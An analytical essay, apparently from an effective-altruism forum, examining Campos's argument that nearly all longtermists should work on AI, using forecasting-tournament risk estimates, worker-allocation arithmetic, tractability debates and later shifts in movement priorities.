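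Superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that leaves many survivors. They gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 2.13 per cent for AI and 1.8 per cent for disease. If every nuclear war of that size caused civilisation to collapse, and one collapse in ten was permanent, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 0.4 per cent, slightly more than the chance they gave of extinction from AI. Rodriguez doubts that even the death of half of humanity would bring down civilisation everywhere, so the true figure is probably much lower. Still, whether nuclear war or AI ranks as the greater existential risk can depend on how likely a reader thinks recovery is.

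The figures for disease are the least reliable. Only seven biological-risk experts answered the final survey, and the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. They also kept questions about extinction by disease out of the team discussions, for the same reason that Stewart gave Campos. So the two groups never debated the estimate that Campos called his biggest crux, on which they differ by a factor of more than 80. Debate might not have narrowed the gap, since Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion on the other risks hardly changed either side's views.

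In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the short-term forecasts with what happened. On the 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so we can't use it to decide which group to trust about extinction.

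Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. It reached that level in July 2025. This favours Campos, because the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk from AI partly reflected doubts that AGI would arrive soon. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent when they assumed AGI by 2070.

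### Epidemics that AI makes easier

Faster progress in AI may also increase the danger from disease. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

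*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a simple model of attacks by individuals. The annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills and helped them plan an attack.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000 worldwide, so neither study provides much evidence about extinction. But both suggest that the risks from AI and from disease are becoming harder to separate. Campos compares them as separate risks, but a pandemic that someone started with AI's help would belong to both.

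People outside AI can also do a lot to prevent a pandemic. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make a known virus, the experts' median estimate of the annual risk rose to 1.25 per cent. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies made their safeguards harder to evade and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The second measure is work for biologists and regulators.

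## Should nearly all longtermists work on AI?

A commenter asked Campos what proportion of longtermists should work on AI. He answered that it would be at least 95 per cent, and probably around 99, if personal preferences played no part. He included community building and the other indirect jobs on his list, and said the figure should change with people's forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

### Where the 95 per cent comes from

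In a reply to Arepo below the essay he wrote with Amber Dawn, Campos compared a 0.5 per cent chance of losing the long-term future to disease with Ord's 10 per cent for AI. Because the risk from AI was 20 times as large, he concluded that 19 out of 20 longtermists should work on it, assuming linear returns for the first few thousand people.

Returns are linear if the thousandth person to join achieves as much as the first. On that assumption, though, 100 per cent of longtermists should work on AI. If a worker does 20 times as much good in AI as in preventing pandemics, moving one more person to AI does more good however many have already moved. This would be true even if AI work were only 1 per cent better.

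A ratio of 20 to 1 does lead to about 95 per cent if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the workforce removes the same share of the risk. Going from 100 workers to 200 then does as much good as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra worker's effect is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number of people already working on it, so it pays to move people between the causes until

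(workers on AI) / (workers on disease) = (risk from AI) / (risk from disease).

This assumes that the two problems are equally tractable. The table applies the rule to Campos's figures, Ord's estimates and the median forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

| Source of the risk estimates | AI's share, if disease is the only alternative | AI's share, if nuclear war is also an option |
|---|---|---|
| Campos's calculation | 95% | not given |
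| Ord | 75% | 74% |
| Superforecasters | 97% | 82% |
| Experts on each cause | 75% | 66% |

Allocating workers by Ord's figures would put a quarter of them on pandemics, five times as many as Campos would leave for all causes other than AI combined. The superforecasters' figures support Campos only if nuclear war is left out of the comparison.

But the rule covers everybody who works on these problems, and longtermists are only some of them. Suppose 1,000 longtermists are choosing between AI and pandemics, and 900 other people already work on pandemics and 100 on AI. On Ord's figures, the best division of all 2,000 people is 1,500 on AI and 500 on pandemics. Pandemics already have more than enough people, so every longtermist should choose AI. If 900 of the other people worked on AI and 100 on pandemics, only 600 of the longtermists should choose AI.

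Campos could have made a better case from how neglected AI safety was than from his ratio. In 2022 far more people outside the movement worked on disease than on AI safety, although much of their work had little to do with extinction. That case has since weakened, because AI safety attracts many people who are not longtermists. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, wrote that a technical safety researcher could start at around $1 million a year at some employers, including shares. Almost nobody was training to work on many of the other problems that advanced AI raises.

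### How solvable each problem is

Futerman objected that the essay covered only AI's importance. Effective altruists usually multiply importance by tractability and neglectedness to estimate what extra work would achieve. In his example, AI is 100 times as likely as disease to cause a catastrophe but 10,000 times less tractable. If equal numbers of people already worked on each, an extra person would do 100 times as much good by working on disease.

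Thomas Kwa replied that such large differences in tractability are rare. He had argued this three months earlier in an essay, where he measured tractability by how much of a problem people would solve if they doubled the resources devoted to it. His baseline is a problem that one doubling has a 10 per cent chance of solving. For a problem ten times less tractable, people would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to get the same chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that, even founding a colony on Mars. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and few important problems that easy remain. So most problems that people seriously consider should differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100.

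This rules out Futerman's factor of 10,000, but it doesn't justify the 95 per cent figure. On Ord's figures, an even split would be best if pandemics were only three times as tractable as AI. If tractability differed by a factor of up to 100 in either direction, AI's share could be anywhere from 3 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

Kwa also allows exceptions, including problems nobody knows how to attack. One reader of his essay pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, saw no promising approach to the core of the problem. Campos's answer to such worries was that people who are confident a problem is existential should probably keep working on it even before they know how to solve it. That is reasonable in a field's early years, when most of the work is finding an approach, but it is less useful for deciding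 whether the field needs 50 or 95 per cent of longtermists.

The extra work might also do harm. Campos said that some important people thought effective altruists had made biological risk worse by spreading dangerous information. But another reader of Kwa's essay cited Luke Muehlhauser, a specialist in AI governance, as saying that almost all the governance projects he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. If so, the size of the risk from AI is no reason to join a particular project until someone can say whether that project would help or harm.

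### Confidence in the model

MathiasKB thought Campos was massively overconfident. He wrote that engineers can barely design a bicycle that works the first time, while Campos was relying on abstract models that nobody could test against results. MathiasKB expected that whatever matters most for the future would be something those models had failed to predict. Futerman added that each assumption in the argument increased the uncertainty, and that a figure as high as 95 per cent required near certainty about all of them.

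Campos replied that uncertainty doesn't stop anyone from comparing expected values. If one cause is many times as important as the others, it can have the highest expected value even with very wide margins of error. He compared this to giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, and not hedging with donations to less cost-effective charities that might transform society. He thought 5 per cent of longtermists would be enough to explore everything else.

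The comparison with malaria donors applies to one person's choice of field, but not to the choices of nearly all longtermists. An ordinary donor gives too little to change how much good the next donation does. Thousands of people moving into one field may change how much good the next person can do there, by enough that a different field becomes the best choice for that person.

Expected value also gives Campos less than he hopes for once he includes the chance that he is wrong. Suppose he turns his 75 per cent confidence in the essay into a 75 per cent chance that his own figure of 0.5 per cent for disease is right, and a 25 per cent chance that disease is as dangerous as AI, at 10 per cent. The expected risk from disease is then

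0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 10% = 2.9%,

and the logarithmic rule gives AI 78 per cent of the workers. The 25 per cent is a pessimistic way to fill in his doubts. But even a 10 per cent chance that disease is as dangerous as AI would bring the share down to 87 per cent. Doubt about the risk from AI could push it back up. If the risk from AI were 50 per cent and disease stayed at 0.5 per cent, AI's share would be 99 per cent.

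Campos told Futerman that his figure was robust because he expected AGI before 2030, too soon for anyone to make a disease that could kill more than 90 per cent of people. His figure therefore depends on one forecast. People who put substantial probability on later dates should also ask how much their work would achieve for each possible date, which Forethought calls "leverage". Research that takes 15 years to produce useful results is useless if AGI arrives in 2029, but it may be the best choice if AGI arrives in 2045.

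### The portfolio objection

One commenter defended the portfolio approach on practical grounds, arguing that the movement had more people who wanted to work on AI safety than jobs and projects for them, so longtermists already doing something else should generally carry on. The commenter added that AI safety still looked weird to most people, and that a community with several causes would attract some who came to AI later.

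Campos answered that the movement would try harder to create projects if it were convinced AI was by far the most important problem. He suspected that people were dividing their efforts among causes because AI safety is hard and because other causes look equally important to anyone who doesn't think about them deeply. He added that people who keep other causes going to recruit for AI should run them differently, since they might want to attract different people.

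Campos was right that a shortage of jobs need not last. By late 2025, MacAskill reported that AI safety training programmes were growing very fast, and he expected billions of dollars in new donations. But while a shortage lasts, it affects what people should do. In a year with 100 openings and 1,000 applicants, most applicants would do more good elsewhere, or by creating openings.

The best argument for a portfolio is that if returns fall as a field grows, even somebody certain of every number would divide people between causes. This holds even if the causes aren't equally important, and the logarithmic rule gives the split.

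### Personal fit and indirect routes

Tom Shlomi agreed with Campos that most of the value of the future depends on whether, when and how people build AGI. But Shlomi thought someone very well suited to nuclear issues might reduce existential risk more by working on them than by moving to AI. Campos expected such cases to be rare because AI work needs so many kinds of skill.

Matt Sharp described a more direct connection. If a state with nuclear weapons believed that a rival was close to deploying AGI, it might attack first, or threaten to. Someone who reduced that risk would be working on both nuclear policy and AI. Campos replied that affecting AGI by chance is very different from choosing a job because it is the best way to affect AGI, and that people who chose jobs that way would seldom end up in nuclear policy.

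Intentions do affect which job a person looks for. A nuclear specialist with AGI in mind might study how states would react to a rival's breakthrough instead of how they secure old warheads. But the same work has the same effect whatever a person's reasons for choosing it.

Stefan Schubert questioned the label "AI-related". He wouldn't apply it to raising money, building up the EA community or designing websites for EA organisations, and preferred to describe them as careers that can be useful for addressing AI risk. Campos agreed, and said he meant that people can roughly measure their impact on the long-term future by asking how their work affects what happens with AI.

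With a definition this broad, the claim risks becoming trivial. If every job that affects AGI counts as working on AI, the nuclear specialist already works on AI, and so does a virologist who keeps people alive until AGI arrives. Nearly all longtermists could then meet Campos's target without changing jobs. If only alignment research and AI governance count, the claim is demanding, but Campos's arithmetic does little to support it. A useful middle reading is that people should choose among jobs by comparing their likely effects on how AI turns out. Shlomi accepted something close to this, but it doesn't establish in advance that anyone should take a job in AI.

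In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) gave at least a 50 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive within six years, but was still funding alternatives to meat. When a reader asked why, Conrad answered that grantmakers have a comparative advantage in the field they know, and that an AI funder would do better to hire somebody with years of experience at an AI non-profit. Conrad also admitted that this might partly be denial.

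In the comments on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a first-year student at a little-known university put the chance of AI that can do AI research by itself at 25 per cent by 2040 and 50 per cent by 2060. Rushing through a degree to try to get into a leading lab would be the right choice if such AI came within five years, but otherwise it would leave the student with shallow skills and little experience. Campos's list offers other routes, such as fundraising or political work, but the student would need time to become good at those too.

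### Useless or merely outweighed

People can argue for leaving other causes either because AI will make other work useless or because that work will still do good, but less than work on AI. Campos relied on the second argument. By 2025 the first had also become common among effective altruists, and that July Clatterbuck and a co-author examined it for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

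They considered three reasons to expect other work to become useless:

- **Aligned AI will solve the other problems.** They replied that intelligence is often not what is missing. Effective treatments for HIV already exist, but political changes in the United States have taken away much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them.
- **Misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters.** If there is a 90 per cent chance of avoiding that, other work keeps most of its expected value.
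- **AI will change the world so much that it is better to wait.** They pointed out that this would count against much current work on AI as well. A field that stops work may also lose the experts it will need later.

They added that AI work could be harmful, since people worried about existential risk had founded and funded some of the companies that sped up AI development.

These replies are convincing against the claim that other projects are useless. But a commenter objected that the analysis left out the main argument for prioritising AI, which is that AI is so important that it outweighs nearly everything else. Clatterbuck doubted that other projects are "never undercut but always outweighed", and gave an example of AI making one more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does only moderate good while few people know how to make the weapons. If AI supplies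 the knowledge, the restrictions matter much more.

That example shows that AI doesn't always reduce the value of other work, but it doesn't show how that work compares with a job in AI. Another commenter suggested that AI might cut the value of work in other causes by 50 to 90 per cent without making it useless. If AI cuts a project's value from 100 units to 30, someone should leave it for AI work only if they could produce more than 30 units there. Neither Campos nor Rethink Priorities estimated what a particular person would achieve in each job. Jooke pointed out this gap to Campos in 2022.

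### How priorities have moved

Effective altruists have moved a long way towards Campos's view since 2022. In March 2025 the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, announced that it would concentrate on AGI and do little or no research on careers in other areas. It wrote in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that most of the very best ways to have an impact with a career now involve helping the transition to AGI go well.

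Even so, 80,000 Hours did not think that everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. It expected that its decision would leave other causes more neglected, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. When choosing what to publish, its staff would ask how much a piece of work helps AI go better rather than how closely it relates to AI. Campos gave Schubert nearly the same test, but 80,000 Hours drew a weaker conclusion from it.

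The meaning of "work on AI" was also changing. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) observed in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* that AI does not fit easily into any of the movement's traditional categories of global health, animal welfare and existential risk. MacAskill thought it was confusing to treat AI as a cause, and saw it as a set of predictions about the world that affect most things people care about, including how the world's poor would share in the gains from AI.

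MacAskill wanted the movement to take up more problems, such as the character and welfare of AI systems, coups that AI makes easier, and how space is governed. He suggested that about 15 per cent of effective altruists should work mainly on causes outside the established ones, which included AI safety and biological risk, and that the share should rise to 30 per cent or more. He thought each of these people would generally contribute more than an additional technical safety researcher would. But these areas had few organisations to join, so he expected most people to do something else until there were more openings.

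He later reported a small survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, in a comment on Hutchinson's essay. Respondents ranked nine causes by where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned AI that seeks power
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with government after AGI
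5. Biological risk
6. The character of AI systems
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other)
9. The government of space

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably not typical even of the summit. The results fit Campos's view that AI matters most, but a political problem ranked above misalignment, the danger at the centre of his essay. In 2022 he had recommended such political questions to newcomers without a technical background. The survey can't test his 95 per cent figure, because it ranked causes without estimating how many people should work on each, and the question was about someone equally able to work on all nine.
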